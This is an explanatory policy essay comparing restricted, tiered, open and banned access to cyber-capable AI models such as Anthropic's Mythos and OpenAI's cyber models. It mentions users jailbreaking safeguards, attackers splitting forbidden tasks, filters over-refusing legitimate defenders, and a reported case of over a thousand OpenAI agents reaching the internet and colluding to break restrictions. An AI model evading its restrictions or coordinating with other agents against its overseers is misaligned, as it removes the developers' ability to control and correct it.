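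Anthropic also practices ordinary disclosure for flaws it finds itself. Its deadline has been 90 days, but for reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. The target is seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch appears before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Shorter deadlines make sense when models find flaws easily, because an attacker with a similar model may soon find the same flaw, and secrecy would then only stop users from learning about it.

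Glasswing differs from this custom because it gives partners a model that finds flaws rather than a report of a single flaw. A report about a flaw in Firefox goes to Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, and is of limited use against anything else. The model works on everybody's software, so a partner could in principle use it against a competitor. There is also no obvious recipient for the model, so somebody has to choose. Schneier and Lie object to Anthropic deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, when the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say.

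The deadline also works differently from the one in ordinary disclosure, where the finder sets a date and the maintainer knows it. The finder can let that date slip, and in June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. With a restricted model, rival developers decide when the head start ends, and partners can only guess when that will be. Anthropic didn't promise to release Mythos Preview to everyone on any date, so people outside the program had no equivalent of the publication that ends an embargo.

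A patch closes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but nothing similar removes a model's ability to find new ones. Stamos described two possible futures to Platformer. In the optimistic one, the new models are one step past human ability, and the world's software contains a huge but finite number of flaws. In the pessimistic one, every new model uncovers kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. One long head start could let defenders fix most of the flaws in the first future, but in the second they would need another with each generation of models.

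### Securing major systems before general release

Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners in April. Boaz Barak, who leans toward wide distribution, urged the company to release it to the public with strict limits instead. He suggested that Anthropic could have the model refuse too many cyber requests at first, or send risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding tool Codex. He argued that developers learn much more about a model once the public uses it.

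Mowshowitz answered "obviously not". He thinks defenders need enough of a head start to secure at least the major systems before general release. One of his reasons is that cyber requests are dual-use. Anthropic's staff had good intentions when they asked Mythos for real exploits, but he doubts any model could reliably recognize such intentions when clever attackers are trying to deceive it.

He also quotes rough damage estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in February, Greenblatt would have expected hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. For a hosted release in early March, with whatever safeguards the company could build in a few weeks, he guessed tens of billions. Greenblatt stressed that he is not a cybersecurity expert and has low confidence in these numbers. If they are roughly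 right, hosting and safeguards would prevent most of the damage, which supports Barak's position. But the remaining damage would be large enough to justify waiting for some repairs.

Fable 5 came out on June 9, only nine weeks after the launch. It passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Barak had proposed something similar. A company executive said Anthropic was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. Users apparently broke through the safeguards soon afterward, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, which accepts that the cautious start was justified. Mowshowitz's distrust of safeguards was therefore reasonable, though a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm anyone did with it.

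Mowshowitz doesn't think a head start solves the problem permanently. Thorough analysis might make important software secure for good, but he thinks it more likely that each stronger model will find another layer of flaws. Attackers may also always have an advantage because they can concentrate on a single weak point, in which case defenders would need to keep a large lead in computing power indefinitely.

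He also passes on a warning that, in the short run, criminals and spies who have been saving secret exploits have a reason to use them quickly, because they now know a patch may be coming. Many small organizations don't install the updates they already have. He advises them to rely on the same software as the big companies, because someone with money and strong AI will be defending it.

### The commercial motive

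Anthropic benefits from calling its model dangerous, because frightening claims attract attention and an exclusive program brings in the world's largest technology companies as customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused the company of fear-based marketing and suggested that the hype was a way to keep advanced AI in a few hands. *Against credulous AI hype* raises the possibility that the model was simply not ready, and that Anthropic was building excitement before selling shares to the public. The company began presenting its planned share offering to investors in November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

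Claims like these can also affect share prices. Shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11% in March after news of the unreleased model leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

Anthropic's defenders reply that withholding a popular product is an expensive way to advertise it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that general access to Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that Wiblin gives no source for this figure. The reply is also weaker if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, because it would then have given up less revenue by turning them away. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has less computing power to spare than OpenAI.

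The behavior of Anthropic's competitors is better evidence. Google and Microsoft sell rival AI products and would have had strong reason to expose a fraud, yet both joined the program. Partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, which counts against the theory that it wasn't ready. The British government's tests also found a real advance. Altman's own company soon announced it would keep GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public because of the same danger.

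Anthropic could still have exaggerated without committing fraud. The security company Aisle reported that small, cheap, public models could recover much of Anthropic's published analysis, and all eight it tested detected one of the main flaws Anthropic had publicized. But Aisle had first isolated the relevant code for them, which removes most of the work, and most of the open models also raised many false alarms. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier gives Aisle's result more weight than Mowshowitz does. Schneier calls the launch "very much a PR play" but thinks the danger is real, regardless of which model first created it.

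Anthropic's profit motive is a good reason not to let it be the only judge of its warning, though it doesn't make the warning false. There was little published evidence in April. Anthropic reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed cases, but Schneier and Lie point out that it didn't say how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. They want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers, none of which requires releasing the model to everyone. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be best suited to host projects like this one.

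## The case for wide access graded by verified identity

A program for fifty or even two hundred organizations leaves out nearly everyone who defends a computer network. Attackers can choose the weakest target, and defenders are scattered across hospitals, town councils, banks and volunteer software projects. Patches from the big vendors reach many of them, but a vendor can't fix a customer's weak passwords or badly configured server, and usually only someone inside the organization can look for such gaps. Supporters of wide access therefore want strong models to reach many thousands of defenders early, with checks that get stricter as the abilities get more dangerous.

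OpenAI has made this case most prominently. A week after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to grant access based on identity checks and other objective criteria, a process the company hoped to automate over time. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

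The argument also depends on how quickly other models catch up. OpenAI expected many developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer strong cyber abilities soon. If they do, limiting access to a short list of partners delays attackers only briefly, but it can leave most defenders without practice when the attacks begin. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favor wide access, since it can sell subscriptions to thousands of security teams instead of fifty.

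### How Trusted Access for Cyber grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may be somebody else's. In the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and a few organizations could ask for more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still banned data theft, malware and unauthorized testing. It also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defenders.

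In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had retrained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could also examine compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders work out what a suspicious file does.

At first, the top tier of this program looked a lot like Glasswing. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up to the wider program, most of them large banks and technology firms. Five were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Unlike Glasswing, the program let individual researchers apply to its lower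 tiers without an invitation.

By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on. If the defender then asks it to attack a live website, it refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies and breaks into a test server. OpenAI said this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and was not meant to be much more capable.

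A fuller version followed in June, along with a partner program that lets approved security vendors use OpenAI's models in their own products (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). Defenders still complained about refusals. In August, OpenAI reorganized the program as Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. The reorganization came days after the company delayed a stronger model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

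A separate filter can block a request to a hosted model, or the model itself can decline because of its training. Blue removed the filter from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to decline less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of high-risk requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login:

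| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so Blue's very poor result doesn't measure how useful it is for the work OpenAI designed it for, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Red isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

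### What OpenAI asks for and what it forbids

Applicants must verify their identity to join, and OpenAI may also ask about their organization, its security skills and their planned work. The company considers whether an applicant could strengthen security more widely, and a large contract doesn't guarantee admission. Individuals must be at least 18 and, since September, must also have a hardware security key, a physical device that protects an account even if a fake login page captures the password.

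Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or build it into products for customers, although vendors can apply to the separate partner program. Some refusals remain even in Red.

By late November 2026, the wide part of the program had fallen behind OpenAI's best models. Blue reduced refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users got the same safeguards as the public. Fewer refusals on that model required Red, which individuals can't apply for, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. These rules follow OpenAI's principle that checks should rise with capability, but an independent researcher who has passed every check available to individuals still has to wait for the strongest tools.

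### Releasing Mythos with refusals

Barak advised releasing Mythos to the public with over-cautious refusals, which would have given more people access than identity checks would. He argued that if Anthropic trusted its safeguards, it could make them strict enough for a general release, and that keeping a powerful model for internal use carried its own risks. Mowshowitz thought attackers would still gain too much too soon.

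The main disagreement is over how well refusals hold up against determined people. One of Mowshowitz's worries is that a model can't tell a good reason for wanting an exploit from a bad one. An over-cautious filter avoids that problem because it blocks nearly all exploit work, whatever the motive. It is less effective against an attacker who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces or finds a jailbreak, and a few successes might do serious damage while most systems remain unpatched.

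The June release of Fable 5, which Anthropic later described as the first step toward wider access, came close to Barak's proposal. But Glasswing partners had been repairing software for more than two months by then, so the release can't show what would have happened if a similar one had taken place in April.

Strict refusals also hinder honest users. In September, the German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer was working in Anthropic's coding tool when a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a file can trigger them even if the question is harmless. He applied for an exemption as an individual and received it. A public model with strict refusals therefore needs some way to exempt defenders, or it will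 do little to help them.

### Access without help

In Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon criticize both companies' designs. They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people had not taken them, so a deadly wave followed when the restrictions ended. Restricted access to AI could end the same way if hospitals and water companies don't get tools that work on their systems in the meantime.

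Ee and Kraprayoon think neither wide nor narrow access solves this. They doubt the market will supply suitable tools on its own, because these customers are small, varied and short of money. Many have been fairly safe so far because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attackers could reach them too.

Ee and Kraprayoon want programs for water, ports and electricity like one the US government runs for hospitals. That program is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and it brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff. One team is building digital copies of hospital networks to test patches without the risk of shutting down a real ward.

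OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner program that lets vendors bring its cyber models to organizations through products and services those organizations already use. In August, Anthropic began working with its partners to put Mythos 5 inside their security products. Customers of these products receive a suggested patch or an alert but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask for an exploit. This gives small organizations some of the benefit without each having to pass a check.

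In October, Anthropic (2026) also launched a program that sends engineers to organizations protecting power grids, water systems and transport networks. The company acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. That acknowledgement supports Ee and Kraprayoon's point, and it comes from the company with the strongest reason to call Glasswing a success.

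### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had been running two programs since the spring. Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Mythos, while the Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, announced a single program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members would move into the highest tier.

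The tiers differ in what users may do with the models. The middle tier is named for red teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The details below come from the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
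| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organizations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A bug hunter who wants Defense Access needs a paid account, a government photo ID, a description of the work and possibly a live selfie. An organization must also give its registration details and attest to basic account security. For Red Team Access, it must promise background checks and prove that it does red teaming. A company's own red team, for example, must name its leader, show that the company has a serious security program, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

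Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Most power and water companies don't need this tier, because defending a grid falls under Defense Access. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline.

The two companies had taken opposite approaches in April, but by the autumn their programs looked alike. Anthropic had opened Mythos to individuals, while OpenAI had put its newest cyber models behind extra approvals. On paper, Anthropic had even become the more open of the two to independent researchers, who could get reduced blocking on Mythos 5.2 but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the written rules don't specify how much work each company's filters stop.

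### What a check lets through

Wide access means processing many applications, and even a good check makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people apply and 1% of them, or 200, are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants but also rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 malicious applicants | 10 | 190 |
| 19,800 honest applicants | 18,810 | 990 |

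The check admits ten malicious users and shuts out 990 defenders. Only about one in 1,900 admitted users is malicious, but 84% of the people rejected are honest. A stricter check that stopped 99% of malicious applicants and rejected 15% of honest ones would admit only two malicious users but shut out 2,970 defenders.

Which check is better depends on what the model can do. Helping ten more criminals analyze malware may hardly matter, since they have other tools, but giving ten people a model that can shut down a power grid could be far too dangerous. The main argument for tiers is that a developer can use the looser check for ordinary defensive work and the stricter one for the most dangerous abilities.

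The number of attempts each applicant gets also matters. If malicious applicants had an independent 5% chance of getting in on each attempt, ten attempts would raise that to about 40%, admitting about 80 of the 200. Honest applicants would benefit more quickly, since a second attempt would cut the number shut out from 990 to about 50. In practice, attempts aren't independent. A forged document that fails once will often fail again, as will an honest applicant who still lacks the right certificate.

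Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff couldn't explain or overturn a result. Around the same time, it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

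### Monitoring after admission

An identity check establishes who somebody is, which is weak evidence of what they will do. A criminal may have a genuine passport and a clean record, and an honest employee may later be bribed or have their account stolen. A well-meaning user can also cause harm if their AI agent attacks a system outside the agreed test. Developers therefore need to monitor what people do after they get access.

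Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it flags eight of the ten malicious users in the example and 1% of the honest ones, reviewers have 196 accounts to examine, 188 of which belong to honest defenders. Automatically cutting off every flagged account would interrupt many of these defenders, possibly while they are responding to an attack, so a person has to look at the evidence first.

The customer data that Anthropic retains serves this purpose, though it has less evidence about exempt customers. Anthropic also limits the program on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access for customers whose use it couldn't see.

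### Small and foreign defenders

The 990 rejected defenders in the example would probably not be a random sample. Under Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these has to supply everything on a longer list:

- a business registration at least a year old
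- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with security certifications
- a recent contract, test report or client reference

A new two-person firm could do excellent work and still not qualify for this tier, and individuals can't apply at all, however skilled they are. Anthropic has a reason for the extra demands, since a criminal can set up a shell company in an afternoon, but the burden falls on the defenders with the least time for paperwork.

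Location can count against an applicant too. The early October version of the rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization might not get access, including its legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the model to other uses, and the risk that someone forces the organization to hand over access. A bank's security team could meet every technical requirement and still be refused because its government can demand the team's login details. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

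These rules make rejection more likely for small and foreign defenders, but we can't tell from the rules how often it happens. Ee and Kraprayoon note that OpenAI has proposed extending its program to allied democratic countries over time. Defenders elsewhere would still depend on vendors' patches or whatever open-weight models they could download.

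## The cases for open release and for lockdown

A downloadable model may be the strongest one available to a defender whom these programs reject. Supporters of open release think tiered access holds back such defenders while attackers use something else. Supporters of lockdown, by contrast, think a program that admits thousands of strangers is already too open, however carefully it checks them.

Advocates of open release argue that restricting access fails to stop attackers and weakens defenders. They also argue that it gives whoever keeps the list of approved users too much control over everyone else. A check that kept out every criminal would answer much of the first argument, but the company running it would be as powerful as before.

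### Whether restriction stops attackers

Criminals have good reasons to avoid closed models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that their developers employ teams to detect and block abuse. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and an attacker can remove their refusals and retrain them for hacking. If attackers mostly use open models, limits on closed models mainly restrict defenders.

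Saxe also thinks defenders may gain more than attackers from the same tool. Defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power, and can test their software before they release it. Skilled, well-funded attackers have less to gain because they can already break into any organization they want by traditional means. He notes that AI tools for tricking people have been around for a few years without transforming crime. He supports wide access to the best cyber capabilities through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and wants American companies to release more open-weight models.

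Others think the question is already settled. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries told organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit such capabilities to well-meaning users. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found that open models are closing the gap in cyber skills. AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* that an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, clearly showed that such models make cyber defense easier.

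### What Nathan Lambert changed and what he kept

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, made a more cautious case the week Mythos was announced. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he objected that critics were turning one specific danger into a general case against open models. People had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both alarms had passed.

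Lambert argued that downloading a model's weights isn't enough to make someone a capable hacker. The user also needs software that lets the model operate tools, and a lot of hardware. He guessed that a model of roughly this size might need about 100 high-end chips, costing around $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to treat his numbers as fact. On this view, an open Mythos would make the best attackers stronger without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

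He also welcomed the usual lag of 6 to 18 months between a capability appearing in a closed lab and an open model reproducing it. He thought that a national ban on open models would only move the field's center to another country, and that the world couldn't keep relying on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

But even then, he found the danger to computer networks more tangible than the earlier fears, and accepted that releasing the weights of models above some level of hacking skill might be "morally grey". He also didn't know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos, or how much defenders could repair with a few months of private access.

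In August, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers the first open model to reach the Mythos threshold. More than a month later, he had seen little public evidence of change. Taking a bolder position than he had in April, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model. He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed within weeks.

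On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered that claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He took back the word "fine", or at least conceded that he should have defined it. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and admitted that "fine" undersells this to anyone who wasn't already expecting turbulence. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and said he was nervous about his view because he isn't a cybersecurity expert.

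He kept most of his other claims. He still thought Rob Wiblin was exaggerating when he said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He found Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but wrote that the chaos had so far been limited to people running large digital products. He also maintained that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. The flaw is serious, but a criminal would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

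Supporters of tiered access can reply that this evidence doesn't test Lambert's claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos to search for flaws for about four months. If the damage since then has been manageable, their repairs may be part of the reason. An open release in April would have given attackers the same capability before most of that work was done.

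Saxe's argument also supports wide access to closed models better than it supports open release, because his plan includes monitoring. A mistake with open weights is also permanent. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety. They would let developers publish a model's weights once credible evidence shows that its risks can be managed, so open release could follow a head start instead of replacing it.

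### Who controls the list

The argument that restricting access concentrates power would apply even if restriction worked. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, warns that limits on access let a few companies and US agencies decide who may use advanced AI and what answers they get.

Its best example concerns distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Fable 5 users normally saw a notice when a risky request went to a weaker model. At launch, requests that looked like distillation also went to a weaker model, but without a notice. A researcher could have studied the weaker model's answers while believing they came from Fable. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible on June 11.

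Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent distillation, because the resulting models can compete with its own. It used the same system against hackers, to protect the public, and against distillation, and users couldn't see when it was protecting itself from competitors.

Governments can use such controls too. The Stimson Center notes that the White House imposed its June export restrictions after a public clash with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which raised suspicion that safety measures could also be used to punish a company. Foreign customers learned that the United States could cut them off at will, so the think tank expects some to turn to Chinese models.

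The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, and it doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. But it worries that less scrupulous companies could later use the precedent to control access for their own ends. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) includes the underlying worry in a list of reasons people support open models: "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?"

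Companies on both sides stand to profit. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi takes the power argument seriously but notes that the chipmaker Nvidia benefits when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. On the other side, leading AI labs or their allies reportedly lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, a claim Lawfare attributes to an Axios source close to the Trump administration.

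Defenders of tiered access can answer part of this objection by proposing to take decisions away from the developer. Auditors could examine refusals, an independent body could hear appeals, and rules could require companies to tell users when they get a weaker model. An end date for each restriction would also help, though Anthropic set none for Mythos Preview. These measures would help little if the government itself abused the list.

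Open release lets anyone download a model without permission, but it doesn't make everyone equally powerful, because running the model costs money. If Lambert's rough figure of $10,000 a day is anywhere near right, a town council would struggle to afford running a model like Mythos for long.

### Putting resilience first

Some critics care more about how well society can withstand a model's misuse than about who has the model. The Stimson Center wants governments to speed up patching, fund more of it, and consider tools that detect intruders by their behavior, which can work even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used. It criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for 2027 while tightening control over models.

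In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want institutions to reform. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will largely determine how soon its effects arrive.

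Resilience works against any attacker. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open one or none.

But resilience takes time to build, and a head start can provide some of that time. Restriction and resilience conflict only if they compete for the same money and attention. The proposed budget cut shows that the administration gave the agency's work a low priority, but it doesn't show that controls on models were the cause. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support differential access, want much the same help for hospitals and utilities.

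### Why supporters of lockdown distrust vetting

Every new member of a trusted-access program is another person or organization that could leak something. Suppose each has the same small chance of letting an attacker in during a year, and that these chances are independent. The risk that it happens at least once grows quickly with the size of the program:

| Organizations admitted | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
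|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

These hypothetical numbers show why better vetting may not reassure a supporter of lockdown. If vetting makes each member ten times safer but the program then grows from 50 members to 1,000, the program ends up riskier than before. For a capability that could kill millions of people, even one failure may be unacceptable.

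Copying makes the problem worse, because a dishonest member can save the exploits a model writes or use its answers to train another model. If the weights leak, checks on users no longer matter. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defenses proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, depend on attackers not having the weights. Someone who accepts this and expects open copies to follow every closed model might conclude that governments have to control who builds such models as well as who uses them.

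Some capabilities may also have no adequate defense, in which case a head start helps little. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favor of openness but raises the concern that AI will speed up science enough to produce many new weapons of mass destruction. Even if defenders can protect infrastructure, "human bodies are a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The post focuses less on terrorists than on the risk of a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions of people. Vetting customers would do little to stop a government that can build its own system.

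Finally, the danger may come from the model itself. In announcing their bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar relied heavily on cases in which AI companies lost control of their own systems. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and checks on its customers would not have prevented the incident.

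Supporters of tiered access can partly answer this arithmetic by pointing out that the table treats all leaks alike. Members of these programs usually send requests to a hosted model and never hold its weights. If a criminal steals a member's password, the developer can close the account, although it can't take back any exploits the criminal has already obtained. Lockdown also leaves some risk, because the developer's employees can leak the weights and spies can steal them. If that happens, the defenders who might have limited the damage will have had no chance to use the model.

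Supporters of tiered access can accept much of the argument that some capabilities have no defense. Ee and colleagues reserve "Deny by Default" for extreme cases, and a developer could remove a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses before giving security firms access. Most software flaws can be fixed, so a case for locking down weapons design doesn't automatically apply to a tool that finds bugs. But vetting users doesn't address the risk of models escaping their developers' control, so tiered access would need separate rules on how companies build and contain such models.

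### Keeping a capability from most people, or not building it

Lockdown can mean keeping a dangerous capability from most people or forbidding everyone to build it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, belongs to the first kind. It combines deterrence between rival states, competition in AI, and nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would limit what users could do. States would keep developing strong AI for their economies and armed forces. This policy is compatible with giving access to a short list of vetted defenders, and differs from Glasswing mainly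 in how far it would go to stop anyone else from getting the capability.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, is of the second kind. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. As the summary words it, the ban has no exemption for the government.

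Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere.

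The case for a ban is strongest if nobody knows how to control such a system, because then nobody is qualified to be a trusted user. The sponsors also argue that companies have failed to restrain themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would, under certain conditions, stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says none has taken meaningful steps to keep that commitment. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety team, who told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

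The bill could also affect models that defenders already use. It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside a company or outside it. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both. If so, Glasswing's partners would have to give up Mythos.

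The summary allows for a milder outcome, in which the new agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities such as making unauthorized cyberattacks. But hacking skill is dual-use, so removing it would also take it away from defenders. Attackers could still use the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI might attract Republican support. Members of the British Parliament have proposed their own ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries, according to Pinsent Masons.

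Supporters of tiered access can also support a ban on superintelligence. *AI 2040*, for example, combines strict limits on future systems with wide access to weaker ones. Supporters of tiered access object to rules broad enough to cover today's security tools, and to a national ban that foreign developers could ignore.

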